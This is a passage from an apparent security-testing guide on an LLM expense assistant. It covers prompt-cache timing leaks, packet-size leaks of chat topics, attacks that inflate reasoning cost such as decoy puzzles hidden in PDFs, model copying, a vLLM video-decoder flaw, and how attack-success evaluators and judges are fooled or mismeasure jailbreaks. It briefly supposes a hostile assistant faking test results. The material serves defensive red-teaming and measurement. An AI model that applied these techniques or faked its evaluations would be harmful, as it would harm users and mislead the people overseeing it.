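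## Testing the software that serves the model

The isolated copy of the expense assistant is also a good place to test its serving layer, the software that receives requests, decodes files, runs the model and returns its output. An attacker may be able to learn a colleague's secrets from how quickly this software responds, keep it busy for hours, or take over the server with a malformed video. Accuracy tests and sets of hostile prompts miss these attacks because they check only the assistant's answers, which can be correct in all three cases.

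### Timing differences from a shared prompt cache

When a model reads a prompt, it calculates a set of numbers for each token from that token and the ones before it. Many prompts begin with the same text, such as a company's standing instructions, so servers often keep these numbers and reuse them for later prompts that start the same way. This is called prompt caching. In *Governing the KV Cache*, Addagada (2026) found that when prompts shared 2,119 tokens, a small open model took 149.6 milliseconds to produce its first token without caching and 32.8 milliseconds with it.

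If several users share a cache, this difference can reveal what they send. An attacker guesses how another user's prompt begins and submits the guess. A fast response suggests that another user recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) turned this into a statistical test that needs only ordinary accounts. The null hypothesis is that the service doesn't cache prompts, so repeated and fresh prompts take equally long. To time a fresh prompt, the tester sends 5,000 random letters. To time a repeated one, a "victim" account first sends such a prompt, and an "attacker" account then sends a prompt that shares only its first 95 per cent. Each request asks for one token of output, so the total response time is the time to the first token. Gu and colleagues collected 250 timings of each kind in random order.

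They compared the two sets with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. Let F(t) be the share of prompts answered within time t. The test finds the widest gap between the two curves:

D = max over t of [F_repeated(t) − F_fresh(t)].

Suppose 70 per cent of the repeated prompts and 20 per cent of the fresh ones get an answer within 300 milliseconds, and no other cutoff gives a wider gap. D is then 0.5. With n response times of each kind and no caching, the chance of a gap at least this wide is roughly exp(−nD²), which for n = 250 is less than 1 in 10²⁷. Gu and colleagues require a chance below 1 in 100 million. At that sample size, a gap of about 28 percentage points meets this threshold even after their correction for running several tests.

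The choice of accounts determines what the test detects. A single account in both roles can show whether the service caches at all, two accounts in one organisation can show whether colleagues share a cache, and accounts in different organisations can show whether customers do. In September and October 2024, Gu and colleagues found caching at 8 of 17 providers and sharing among customers at 7. At least five providers made changes after hearing of the results, so the list of vulnerable services is out of date. The method is still useful, and even the most demanding version, in which the victim sends each prompt 25 times in case the provider spreads requests over several servers, cost between 1.69 and 8.44 dollars.

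A negative result is harder to interpret. Gu and colleagues found no difference in DeepSeek's response times, even though its interface reported that it had used its cache. *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) found that the difference shrinks when the shared text is short, the model is small or the graphics processor is fast. Under heavy load it disappears, because requests spend most of their time waiting in a queue. The tester should therefore run the audit when traffic is low, with prompts as long as the product's own. Gu and colleagues, however, saw no clear effect of model size on one provider's service, possibly because that provider runs its larger models on more hardware, which would hide the effect.

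The test can also fail if prompts meant to be fresh are already cached, which makes both sets equally fast. A company that runs its own server can rule this out by checking the server's count of cache hits. Addagada did so, requiring a hit rate below 5 per cent for the fresh prompts and measuring 0.7 per cent. He also discarded times too short for the processor to have done the work, and required two separate runs to agree.

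An attacker who finds a shared cache can confirm a guessed prompt much more easily than reconstruct an unknown one. Reconstructing a prompt word by word requires detecting one additional cached token at a time, which Gu and colleagues couldn't do reliably. Each guess also enters the cache and can spoil the next measurement. Addagada points out that if a server matches text in blocks of 16 tokens, an unknown block of free text has about 10⁸³ possibilities. If the block is a standard form with one eight-digit account number, there are at most 100 million, and an attacker can check whether somebody recently submitted a particular number with a single request.

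The expense assistant has this weakness if it puts claims into a standard form. It probably sends every employee's requests through one account with the model provider. Even if the provider keeps its customers' caches separate, the employees would then share one cache. The tester therefore has to repeat the audit through the assistant, using two employee accounts.

One remedy is to place each employee's number at the start of the prompt, because a cached match ends at the first difference. Another is a setting in vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models, that gives each user a separate part of the cache. *Mirage* (2026) notes that separating users also loses the time saved on text they share. Pennas and colleagues separate only text that several users reuse in a suspicious way, and report up to 70 per cent more cache reuse than with full separation. After applying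 a remedy, the company can rerun the audit to check that prompts repeated from another account are now as slow as new ones.

### What encrypted traffic reveals

Chat services usually stream their answers, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model produces it. Encryption hides the words but adds only a fixed amount to the length of each message. Someone who controls the network, such as a hotel's wi-fi, can record the size of every packet and the time between packets.

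In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) of Microsoft tested whether such a record reveals the subject of a conversation. They wrote a question about whether money laundering is legal in 100 different wordings and sent each wording 100 times to each of 28 models, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers on the sizes and times of the encrypted packets, then tested the classifiers on wordings kept out of training.

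They scored the classifiers on precision averaged over different levels of recall. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and recall is the share of the topic's conversations that the classifier flags. Random guessing would score about 50 per cent. The results table shows the best classifier above 97 per cent for 17 of the models, although the text gives the figure as 98.

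In real traffic, few conversations are about money laundering. If there are 10,000 other conversations for each one on the topic, and the classifier has recall R and wrongly flags a share F of the others, then

precision = R / (R + 10,000 × F).

McDonald and Bar Or estimate that precision would be 100 per cent for 17 models at a recall of 5 to 20 per cent. For GPT-4.1 mini, estimated precision falls from 100 per cent at a recall of 20 per cent to 10.5 per cent at a recall of 50 per cent. A single false alarm among about 2,340 unrelated test conversations would explain this drop, since with that false-alarm rate F, 10,000 × F is 4.27 and 0.5 / (0.5 + 4.27) is 10.5 per cent. A precision of 100 per cent therefore seems to mean that there were no false alarms in a sample of that size. The true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1 in 780, which would put precision below 2 per cent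 at a recall of 20 per cent.

The leak is real, but the study doesn't show that an eavesdropper could pick out one conversation in 10,000 without many mistakes. McDonald and Bar Or warn that these figures are extrapolations. Their classifiers also improved with more training data, so a well-funded eavesdropper might do better.

OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI introduced defences after all the study's measurements but before its publication. Adding random text to each packet lowered the score for GPT-4o mini on Microsoft's service from 97.5 to 92.9 per cent. Sending five tokens at a time lowered the same model's score on OpenAI's service from 98.2 to 94.8 per cent, and worked much better for most other models.

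To test the expense assistant, the security team can ask it about medical claims and ordinary claims in many wordings, record the traffic with a standard packet-capture program, and train a classifier to tell the two subjects apart from that traffic. The team should ask the questions in random order, because otherwise the classifier may learn differences in network conditions at different times of day. The team also needs many ordinary conversations, since 200 are too few to measure a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000. Answers sent by e-mail arrive whole, so their traffic reveals little beyond their length.

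Running the model on the company's own computer keeps this traffic off the network, but another program on that computer may still learn something from the processing time. Many newer vision models cut a picture into a number of pieces that depends on its shape. In *Shape and Substance*, Hadad and Guri (2026) describe a design that makes three pieces from a tall photograph and five from a square one. In their tests, square pictures took about 2.3 times as long as rectangular ones, and timing alone always revealed the shape. This could matter on a shared machine that processes medical scans, though the shape of a receipt is rarely sensitive.

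### Requests that use up time and money

A request that takes much longer than usual can also be an attack. Shumailov and colleagues started this line of research in 2021 with sponge examples, inputs that make a network do as much work as possible. *Inducing High Energy-Latency of Large Vision-Language Models with Verbose Images* (Gao, Bai and colleagues, 2024) explains that sponge examples do this by making the values inside the network as large as possible.

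For a model that writes text, it is simpler to make the answer longer, because every token takes additional work. Gao and colleagues found that energy use and response time rise roughly in line with the length of the answer. They then altered pictures slightly so that models would keep writing. A model stops when it chooses a special end token, so their search lowers the average probability of that token over all N positions in the answer:

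L₁ = (1/N) × Σ pᵢ(end).

This is not enough on its own, because a model that writes its usual sentence tends to stop where it usually would, so the search also makes each word less predictable and the model's internal values more varied. Averaged over four open models, the pictures made answers 7.87 times as long on one collection of photographs and 8.56 times as long on another.

These models are old and small, the main attack requires their weights, and the task was writing captions. A normal caption is short, so one eight times as long may still take very little compute. However, a tester who has the weights needs little new code to run the attack, because it uses projected gradient descent (PGD), the search method in the older robustness libraries, with a different loss.

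Reasoning models are easier targets because they write out intermediate steps before they answer. *Inducing Overthink* (2026) describes *OverThink*, an attack that gives the model a decoy problem that takes a lot of reasoning. Another attack, *Deadlock*, keeps the model in a nearly endless loop by making it begin new steps with words such as "Wait" or "But". *RECUR* (2026) lists other methods. Some use gradients to find a suffix that prolongs the reasoning, and others need no access to the model. A supplier could try the decoy method on the expense assistant by putting a hard puzzle in a PDF comment. The assistant might still process the invoice correctly, so nobody would notice the attack from its answer.

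The computation needed for a response can grow faster than the number of tokens. *ReasoningBomb* (2026) gives a formula in which one term grows with the square of the combined length of the reasoning and the answer, because the model takes account of all earlier tokens when it generates each new one. Ten times as many tokens make that term 100 times as large, although other terms grow more slowly.

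To measure an attack, the tester compares it with the same request without the hostile content. Suppose the model writes 60 tokens a second and costs 1 dollar per million input tokens and 5 dollars per million output tokens:

| | Ordinary invoice | Same invoice with a puzzle | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | 2,000 | 2,100 | 1.05 |
| Reasoning and answer tokens | 300 | 12,000 | 40 |
| Writing time | 5 seconds | 200 seconds | 40 |
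| Cost | $0.0035 | $0.0621 | 18 |

The attack easily exceeds the limit in the threat table, which was ten times the median processing time. A stranger who sends 20 such invoices a day adds only about $1.20 to the bill but keeps the model generating text for over an hour. If the assistant handles claims one at a time, honest employees have to wait. The tester should also submit ordinary claims during the attack and measure how long they take, since delays for other users are the main harm.

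The token count has to come from the server's log or the provider's usage record, because the visible answer may leave out the reasoning. The tester should run each file several times and report the highest count as well as the median. The baseline should include long but genuine documents, such as a 40-page invoice, or the company may set a limit that blocks honest claims. If the assistant has a limit, the tester should check that a claim that reaches it goes to finance and does not disappear or end in a half-finished payment.

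Some files take a lot of memory or time to process before the model reads them. A white image of 30,000 by 30,000 pixels compresses into a small file, but takes up 2.7 gigabytes of memory once the software decodes it at three bytes a pixel. The tester should record memory use and decoding time separately from the model's running time. The tests also need a spending limit, and the provider's permission if the model runs on somebody else's servers.

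### Copying the model and identifying its training data

The model extraction and membership inference attacks in older libraries such as the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) work well on classifiers, such as a model that scores the company's claims for fraud. An extraction test measures how often the copy agrees with the original, and that figure needs a baseline. If the fraud model approves 95 per cent of claims, a "copy" that approves everything agrees with it 95 per cent of the time without learning anything. Agreement on the claims the original flags is a more useful measure. The tester should also report the number of queries. An employee who wants to know only the limit for automatic approval doesn't need to copy the model. By halving the range with each claim, the employee can find a whole-dollar limit between 1 and 1,000 dollars with about ten claims, which takes two days at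 five claims a day.

Agreement is harder to define for a large language model, because two correct answers can use different words. Two models may also agree because they learned from similar text, even if neither copied the other. The tester therefore has to measure the copy's agreement with the target before and after training it on the target's answers, and count only the increase. Even a large increase on expense claims shows only that the copy does this job well, not that the attacker has recovered the original model.

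Leaks of particular facts about a model are easier to verify. An attack that recovered a layer of weights from commercial models relied partly on the probabilities the interface returned with each token, so a tester should check whether the product exposes these. Cache timing can also reveal a model's design. A decoder-only model processes each token without using later ones, so the cached beginning of a prompt stays valid when the ending changes. An encoder uses the whole text to process every token, so a new ending makes the cache useless. Gu and colleagues found cache hits for prompts with different endings in an OpenAI model that turns text into vectors, and inferred that it was decoder-only, which OpenAI hadn't made public.

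*Steal the Patch Size* (2026) does something similar for vision models. The attacker shows the model grids with cells of different sizes and looks for sizes at which its accuracy repeatedly drops. The drops came at multiples of 14 pixels for Claude models and 16 pixels for GPT-4.1 mini, which suggests that the models divide images into patches of those sizes. The results also indicate whether the service resizes every image to a fixed size. This is a small leak, but it could help an attacker prepare an image that changes before it reaches the model.

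Testing for membership inference requires records known to be in the training data and comparable records known not to be. Suppose the attack flags 30 of 1,000 members and 10 of 1,000 non-members. Its overall accuracy is only 51 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, but when the groups are equal in size, a flagged record is three times as likely to be a member as a non-member.

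A company that uses somebody else's language model usually doesn't have a reliable list of the documents the model was trained on. It might guess that the training data included older public documents and not newer ones, but an attack could then tell the two groups apart by their dates and topics without detecting membership. Near-copies also make membership hard to detect. If a standard hotel invoice was in the training data, the model may assign similar probabilities to thousands of other invoices from that hotel. Many interfaces also hide the token probabilities that the usual attack needs, so a negative result may mean only that the tester didn't have enough access.

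The test makes sense if the company trains a model on its own claims. Before training, the tester writes 200 invented receipts and randomly chooses 100 to include in the training data. Afterwards, the tester measures the model's error on all 200. If the error falls below a threshold for 40 of the included receipts and 1 of the others, the model has clearly memorised some of its training data. Dates and topics can't explain the difference, because the tester chose the receipts at random. The tester should turn off the search of earlier claims during this test, because the assistant could otherwise look up a receipt it hadn't learned in training.

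### Flaws in file decoders and servers

A flaw in the software that decodes uploaded files can give an attacker control of the whole server. NVD's *CVE-2026-22778*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes an example in vLLM that was published in February 2026. vLLM responded to an invalid image with an error message that contained a memory address. Operating systems place data at random addresses so that attackers can't find it, and the leaked address reduced the number of possibilities from 4 billion to about 8.

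The second part of the attack used a malformed video. vLLM passed videos to the image-processing library OpenCV, which used its own copy of FFmpeg, a program for reading audio and video. A flaw in that copy let the video write beyond the memory set aside for it. An attacker who combined the two flaws could run commands on the server. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* rates the problem as critical because the attacker needs no login and no action by a user. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-565* (2026) adds that requiring an access key didn't help, because one route processed the video before checking the key.

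Testing the model with hostile prompts would not have found this flaw, because the damage happens before the model reads anything. A dependency check could have found it once the advisory appeared. In that check, the security team lists every component and its version, compares the list with public advisories, and updates whatever is vulnerable. The flaw affects vLLM versions from 0.8.3 up to, but not including, 0.14.1.

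The list has to include components inside other components. A scan that reads only the names of installed Python packages would list vLLM and OpenCV but could miss the copy of FFmpeg inside OpenCV. The choice of database also affects how soon a team learns of a flaw. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) dates from 2 February, while OSV's copy of the Python record dates from 29 June. A team that relied on OSV's copy alone would have learned of the flaw almost five months later.

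The team also has to find out whether an attacker can reach the flaw. According to OSV, servers without a video model are not affected. The expense assistant accepts no videos in its app, but it might run a model that can read them, and the server might accept them from anyone who can connect to it. A tester with no knowledge of machine learning can send the server a short, harmless video and check that it refuses it. The same tester can send a damaged picture to see whether error messages reveal memory addresses or file paths, and send requests without a key to see which routes respond before checking for one.

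Dependency checks find only known flaws. To look for unknown ones, testers use fuzzing, in which they feed a program many altered files and watch for crashes, hangs and memory errors. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-N0ZPQQQ6 · ffmpeg/ffmpeg*, a vulnerability report, describes an altered audio input that made an FFmpeg decoder write beyond its memory. AddressSanitizer, a tool that checks each use of memory, detected the error. Without such a tool, a program may keep running after a small memory error, and the tester may miss it.

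Random changes alone rarely reach much of a program's code. If a decoder requires a particular four-byte marker, a random guess has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of matching it. Good fuzzers therefore start from valid files and keep the changes that make the program run new parts of its code. A report should give the number of files tested, the share of the code they reached, and the number of distinct faults found. A million files can run without a crash and still test little of the decoder if most of them fail the first format check.

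Even large-scale fuzzing can miss serious flaws. Google's security team was already fuzzing FFmpeg on a large scale when Jurczyk and Coldwind (2014) wrote *FFmpeg and a thousand fixes*. InfoQ's *AI-Enabled Security Researchers Discover How a Crafted Video Can Provide Attackers Access* (2026) reports on PixelSmash, a critical flaw that had been in FFmpeg for 16 years despite this kind of testing. *21 Zero-Days in FFmpeg*, by the security company depthfirst, claims 21 more previously unknown flaws. depthfirst has a commercial interest in such findings, but the general point holds even if its count is wrong.

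The expense company is unlikely to find much in FFmpeg that Google missed, so it would do better to fuzz its own upload handler and the code that passes files between components, which nobody else tests. It can start with a few hundred invented receipts, PDFs and voice notes, alter them, and run the altered versions on the isolated copy of the assistant. It should also assume that some decoder has an unknown flaw, and run the decoders in a separate process that has no passwords, payment rights or network access. The tester can check this protection by trying to reach the payment system from inside that process.

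### Which tests need access to the model

An ordinary security team can do more of this work than the subject suggests, but it will need help wherever a test uses gradients, token probabilities or training data:

| Test | Access needed | Can a security team run it unchanged? |
|---|---|---|
| Cache-timing audit | Two user accounts; the server's cache counter is useful | Yes, with some basic statistics |
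| Packet sizes and times | A place to record the traffic | Yes for the recording; the classifier takes some machine-learning skill |
| Long documents, decoy problems and oversized pictures | Ability to submit files, and a record of tokens and time | Yes, as an extension of load testing |
| Pictures optimised to prolong answers | Weights and gradients | No |
| Copying a classifier | Many queries and their answers | Mostly, with an older library |
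| Copying a language model | Many queries, and a second model to train | No |
| Membership inference | Known training records, and usually token probabilities | No |
| Dependency check | A full list of installed components | Yes |
| Fuzzing of decoders and upload software | A copy of the software, preferably with its source code | Yes |

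## Checking whether a reported success rate can be trusted

An attack success rate (ASR) depends on an evaluator, which decides whether each attempt worked. If the evaluator makes enough mistakes, a vulnerable assistant can look safe or a safe one can look vulnerable. The rate also depends on what the evaluator counts as a success and how many attempts each result is based on.

### How evaluators decide and where they go wrong

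The simplest evaluators match words. Some search for refusal phrases such as "I cannot" and count any answer without one as a successful attack, while others search for a string the attack tried to make the model produce. Word matching takes little compute and always gives the same result for the same answer, but it ignores context. Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, describe a model that promised to write unethical content, which the evaluator recorded as a refusal because the answer contained the word "unethical". In another case, an attack worked but the evaluator missed it because the model left out a colon.

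Trained classifiers learn from labelled examples of harmful and harmless answers. They handle unusual wording better, but they can only recognise the kinds of harm their developers included. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's Moderation service missed 35 of 48 successful attacks. The service has no category for misinformation, and 23 of the 35 missed answers were responses to requests for content such as fake news. It also scored each answer without the request, and flagged refusals that mentioned bombs.

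Language-model judges usually receive the request, the answer and a rubric (written instructions for scoring). They can take context into account but sometimes misapply the rubric. In one case from Brokman and colleagues, a model gave two answers side by side, one refusing and one explaining how to hide one's tracks online. The judge detected the advice but scored the attack as a failure because the response included a refusal.

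*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared three language-model judges and a trained classifier with the majority votes of human reviewers on 596 answers. When the judges reported a successful attack, they were right 81 to 94 per cent of the time, but they found only 6 to 65 per cent of the successful attacks. The classifier found 97 per cent, and 84 per cent of its reported successes were correct. On these answers, the classifier would therefore report about 17 per cent too many successes, while the least sensitive judge would report 6 or 7 for every 100 that occurred.

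State checks, such as those coded in AgentDojo, don't have to interpret language, but they can miss unexpected changes. A check that runs too early can also miss a delayed payment.

The other evaluators are usually judged against human reviewers, who also make mistakes. Wan and colleagues point out that a reviewer who can program can tell whether code would work but may accept an invented claim about the history of an unfamiliar country. Reviewers also disagree about borderline answers, as MUSE's did about where full compliance begins.

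Adding more judges doesn't reliably fix these problems. In *Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing*, Fujiyama and Shamim (2026) found that their best single model confirmed 97 per cent of a set of security findings, while a majority vote of six models confirmed 55 per cent. Each model nearly always gave the same verdict when asked again. Running a judge twice therefore tests its consistency but gives little evidence of its accuracy.

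### The same answers under different evaluators

Brokman and colleagues were among the first to measure how often scanners misjudge attacks. They ran garak, PyRIT, Giskard and CyberSecEval against four language models and labelled more than 1,000 answers by hand. In the worst case, garak's evaluator was wrong about 37 per cent of the time. PyRIT and Giskard, which relied more on language-model judges, appeared more reliable.

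That ranking is less certain than the general finding. The results list a margin of error of 0.1 per cent for one set of 20 PyRIT prompts, but one wrong verdict in 20 would be a 5 per cent error. The versions tested date from 2024, so the figures are a poor guide to the current tools.

In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) tested garak by running 25 attack categories against three models, three times each, and collecting about 23,000 answers. Garak's default evaluators, most of which match words or patterns, scored every answer. Then Grok 4.1, a language model from xAI, scored the same answers using a general rubric. Because the answers were identical, any difference in scores came from the evaluators.

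The two evaluators disagreed on more than 5 per cent of the answers in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six. In the "Misleading" category, they disagreed 97 per cent of the time. Two evaluators that guessed at random would disagree about half the time, so a rate of 97 per cent suggests a badly chosen rule rather than chance, although Erez and colleagues describe disagreement above 50 per cent as nearly random.

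To find out which evaluator was right, the researchers had a third model, GPT-5.2, check the answers in the 22 categories using more detailed instructions. The default evaluators agreed with GPT-5.2 on 72 per cent of the answers, and Grok agreed with it on 89 per cent. The study calls these figures accuracy, although they measure agreement with another language model. One of the researchers labelled 200 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93 per cent of them.

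If GPT-5.2 was wrong on 7 per cent of all the answers, the default evaluators' true accuracy lies between about 65 and 79 per cent, and Grok's between about 82 and 96 per cent. Grok is therefore probably more accurate than the default evaluators, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

In four of the 22 categories, though, the default evaluators agreed with GPT-5.2 more often than Grok did. For attacks that try to make a model repeat memorised text, they agreed with GPT-5.2 in 88 per cent of cases, while Grok did so in 79 per cent, perhaps because looking for an exact string suits that task. In the "Topic" category, which tests whether a model will discuss controversial subjects, no evaluator agreed with GPT-5.2 more than 63 per cent of the time. That category's definition of success may be too vague for any evaluator to apply.

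A company doesn't have to replace every rule. Using Grok only in the few categories where it helped most raised accuracy from 72 to 82 per cent and added 15 cents to the cost of a full scan, which was about 15 dollars. Accuracy peaked when Grok judged 17 of the 22 categories and fell slightly when it judged them all.

The share of answers on which two evaluators disagree sets only the maximum difference between their ASRs. If they disagree on 10 per cent of answers, their ASRs can differ by up to 10 percentage points, but can also be the same if the disagreements cancel out.

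### Criteria and cutoffs

Wan and colleagues measured how often this kind of cancellation hides mistakes. They used an attack called GCG, which adds a computed string of text to a harmful request, on two older Llama models. One of the researchers labelled all 1,040 answers and counted 48 successes, a rate of 4.6 per cent. Five of the eight evaluators they tested gave these results:

| Evaluator | Successes missed, of 48 | Failures counted as successes, of 992 | Resulting ASR |
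|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3, a classifier | 3 | 20 | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with stated criteria | 9 | 8 | 4.5% |

OpenAI Moderation's success rate is only one percentage point above the human rate, but 45 of the 58 answers it flagged came from failed attacks. A company that used those 58 answers to decide what to fix would spend most of its time on refusals. The HarmBench classifier missed many successes here, while Gao's trained classifier flagged too many answers, so readers can't assume that all classifiers err in the same direction.

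When a judge gives a score instead of a yes or no, the evaluator has to choose which scores count as a successful attack. GPT-4o rated the answers for harm from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 and above gave an attack success rate of 4.6 per cent, while counting only a 5 gave 1.3 per cent. A different prompt with a scale from 0 to 10 produced rates between 5.6 and 6.2 per cent whatever the cutoff, because most scores were close to 0 or 10. Publishing the full distribution of scores lets readers see how much the cutoff matters.

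Some of the disagreement comes from different ideas of harm. When one model answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates, two evaluators flagged the story for violence and two others treated it as a joke. Wan and colleagues distinguish whether the model did what the request said from whether its answer could cause harm. For example, an answer presented as a bomb recipe that actually describes how to make a sauce complies in form but doesn't help anyone build a bomb.

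Few studies openly choose what counts as harm. A review of 76 papers on red teaming found that only five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Many of the others took a definition from earlier work or left the decision to the evaluator.

One person assigned all the human labels in this experiment, and other reviewers might have judged some cases differently. With only 48 successes, small differences between evaluators mean little. The effect of the cutoff doesn't depend on those labels, since the scores were the same in both calculations.

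### Success checks that an attacker can satisfy

An evaluator may also rely on evidence that the attacker wrote. Fujiyama and Shamim studied a tool that looks for flaws in web services and runs a coded check to confirm each one. They fooled nine of its 15 checks by changing what the service returned, and all nine relied on content the attacker could write. The other six relied on a secret value the tester generated, a signal sent to the tester through another channel, or data read back from the server.

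The number of conditions in a check didn't determine whether it could be fooled. A check that used 14 fixed values resisted, while one with a single time limit was fooled. The researchers then predicted from the source code which of 16 other checks would fail. Thirteen predictions were correct without assuming that the attacker could add a line break. All 16 were correct with that assumption, which the researchers added after a wrong prediction.

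One check looked for words that suggest a service is exposing sensitive data. Adding the harmless sentence "no password is returned to the client" made two versions of this check report a flaw in 88 per cent of cases. The shortest forgery was three characters long. Language-model judges took longer forgeries, with median lengths of 20 to 79 characters, but still failed in most of the cases tried. These judges were open models of modest size, so larger commercial ones may do better.

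The expense assistant's tester can make the same mistake even when nobody is trying to fool the test. Suppose a hostile receipt instructs the assistant to write "PAYMENT RELEASED", and the evaluator searches the answer for those words. If the assistant warns the employee about the instruction and quotes it, the evaluator wrongly records a successful attack. The success conditions in the threat table avoid this problem, because quoting a receipt doesn't create an entry in the payment record or reveal a string planted in a colleague's record.

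Stricter checks can miss real problems. Fujiyama and Shamim tried a rule that confirmed a finding only if it was supported by evidence the attacker couldn't write or by two separate signals. The rule reduced false confirmations under attack from 97 per cent to zero, but it confirmed only 18 per cent of 39 findings that the original tool had accepted. The original tool's own checks had labelled those findings, so some of the labels may have been wrong. A third verdict, "escalate", sent uncertain cases to a person instead of discarding them, but under attack that person would have to review 97 per cent of cases.

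These protections also assume that the attacker is an outsider. If the system being tested is hostile, it may receive the tester's secret value or the address for the outside signal and use either to fake a result. A tester who suspects the assistant should read the payment record through a separate route and keep the expected values out of the prompt.

### Correcting a rate for the evaluator's mistakes

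If testers know how often an evaluator errs, they can estimate the true rate. Let t be the true success rate, s the share of successes the evaluator catches (its sensitivity, or recall), and f the share of failures it wrongly flags. The rate it reports is then

r = s × t + f × (1 − t).

Suppose an evaluator catches 90 per cent of successful attacks and wrongly counts 5 per cent of failed ones as successes. If 35 of 1,000 attacks succeed, a true rate of 3.5 per cent, the evaluator counts about 32 of the 35 successes and 48 of the 965 failures as successful. It therefore reports a success rate of 8 per cent, more than twice the true one, and most of the attacks it counts as successes are actually failures.

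Solving the equation for t gives the correction:

t = (r − f) / (s − f) = (0.08 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) ≈ 0.035.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way and calls it the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the researchers who published it in 1978. The tester needs a set of human-labelled answers to estimate s and f. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) also gives a method for calculating a confidence interval around the corrected rate, which matters because small errors in s and f can change the result considerably.

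When successes are rare, f matters most. Suppose people label 100 attempts as failures and the evaluator wrongly flags 5 of them as successes. The estimate of f is 5 per cent, but the 95 per cent interval runs from about 1.6 to 11.3 per cent. Even if r and s are exact, the corrected rate could be anywhere from zero to about 7 per cent. With 50 wrong flags among 1,000 labelled failures, the range for the corrected rate narrows to between about 2 and 5 per cent.

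It may be easier for a person to read every answer the evaluator flags, about 80 in the example, and discard the false alarms. The 32 successes that remain mean the rate is at least 3.2 per cent. The person should also check a random sample of the other 920 answers for successes the evaluator missed, though a small sample may not include any of them.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when s and f are close together. If an evaluator flags 30 per cent of successes and 25 per cent of failures, the denominator is 0.05, so an error of one percentage point in r changes the corrected success rate by 20 points. It's better to find another evaluator in that case.

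Reusing values of s and f from another system assumes that the evaluator makes the same mistakes on both. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that language-model judges that did well on ordinary answers could do worse when the attack or target model changed. The labelled answers should therefore come from the system and attacks being tested.

### What a rate of zero rules out

A test with no successes still leaves room for a true rate above zero. If each of 300 independent attempts has a chance p of success, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result:

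p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

The 95 per cent upper bound is therefore about 1 per cent. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a quick approximation: 3 per cent for 100 attempts and 0.3 per cent for 1,000. Even 1 per cent can be too high for a payment system that allows many attempts.

The bound applies only if the attempts are independent. If the 300 attempts were 10 wordings of each of 30 requests, and every wording of a request gives the same result, the test contains only 30 independent attempts and the bound rises to about 9.5 per cent. The bound also covers only attacks like the ones in the test, not adaptive ones.

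The calculation assumes that the judge would have caught any success. If the judge catches only 90 per cent of successes, the upper bound rises slightly, to 1.1 per cent. With the least sensitive judge in Gao's study, which caught 6 per cent, the bound would be about 17 per cent. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that handle transactions, concludes that when a judge reports no successes, the result can't put any upper bound on the true rate without independent human data. This is right when nobody knows the judge's sensitivity, because a judge that never reports a success would also produce a zero.

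Before trusting a reported success rate of zero, the tester should run the evaluator on many handmade examples of successful attacks, as varied as real ones, and repair or replace it if it misses several. Testing it on one known success, as when choosing it, is not enough.

### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for concluding from attack success rates that one model is safer than another. The rates must estimate things that are meaningful to compare (conceptual coherence), and each rate must measure what it is supposed to measure (measurement validity).

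One published comparison lacks conceptual coherence because its two success rates measure different things. It reported that the Generation Exploitation attack succeeded on 89 per cent of requests, against 31 per cent for GCG. But Generation Exploitation produced 392 answers to each request and selected the most promising, while GCG produced only one. A request with a 1 per cent chance of success per answer would succeed at least once in 392 answers about 98 per cent of the time. The gap therefore doesn't show which method works better when both get the same number of tries.

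Chouldechova and colleagues sent plain harmful requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a high randomness setting. For 83 per cent of the requests, at least one attempt succeeded. The best specialised attack in an earlier study reached 88 per cent on the same model. That study used a different judge, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but repetition alone may explain much of the specialised attack's success. A report on a new attack should show that it succeeds more often than the plain request repeated the same number of times.

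A reported success rate can be invalid because some of the test requests are not clearly harmful. One widely cited set of 160 "harmful" requests included a question about using adult dating apps successfully. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that complying with only one of the set's ten requests on political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy at the time. A model that answers the other nine sensibly would score worse on safety than one that refuses them.

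An evaluator can also make one system look safer than another even when it is equally accurate on both. Suppose attacks on systems A and B both truly succeed half the time, and the evaluator correctly judges 80 per cent of the answers from each. For A, it catches 76 per cent of the successes and wrongly flags 16 per cent of the failures. For B, it catches 90 per cent of the successes and wrongly flags 30 per cent of the failures. The expected ASR is then 46 per cent for A and 60 per cent for B. A buyer comparing these rates would choose A, although the difference comes entirely from the evaluator's errors.

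Changing the evaluator can even reverse which of two models appears easier to attack. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an experiment in which a rule-based evaluator gave success rates of 24 per cent for Claude Haiku and 40 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a language-model judge gave 64 per cent for Haiku and 36 per cent for Sonnet. At most one of these rankings can be right, and the success rates alone don't show which one.

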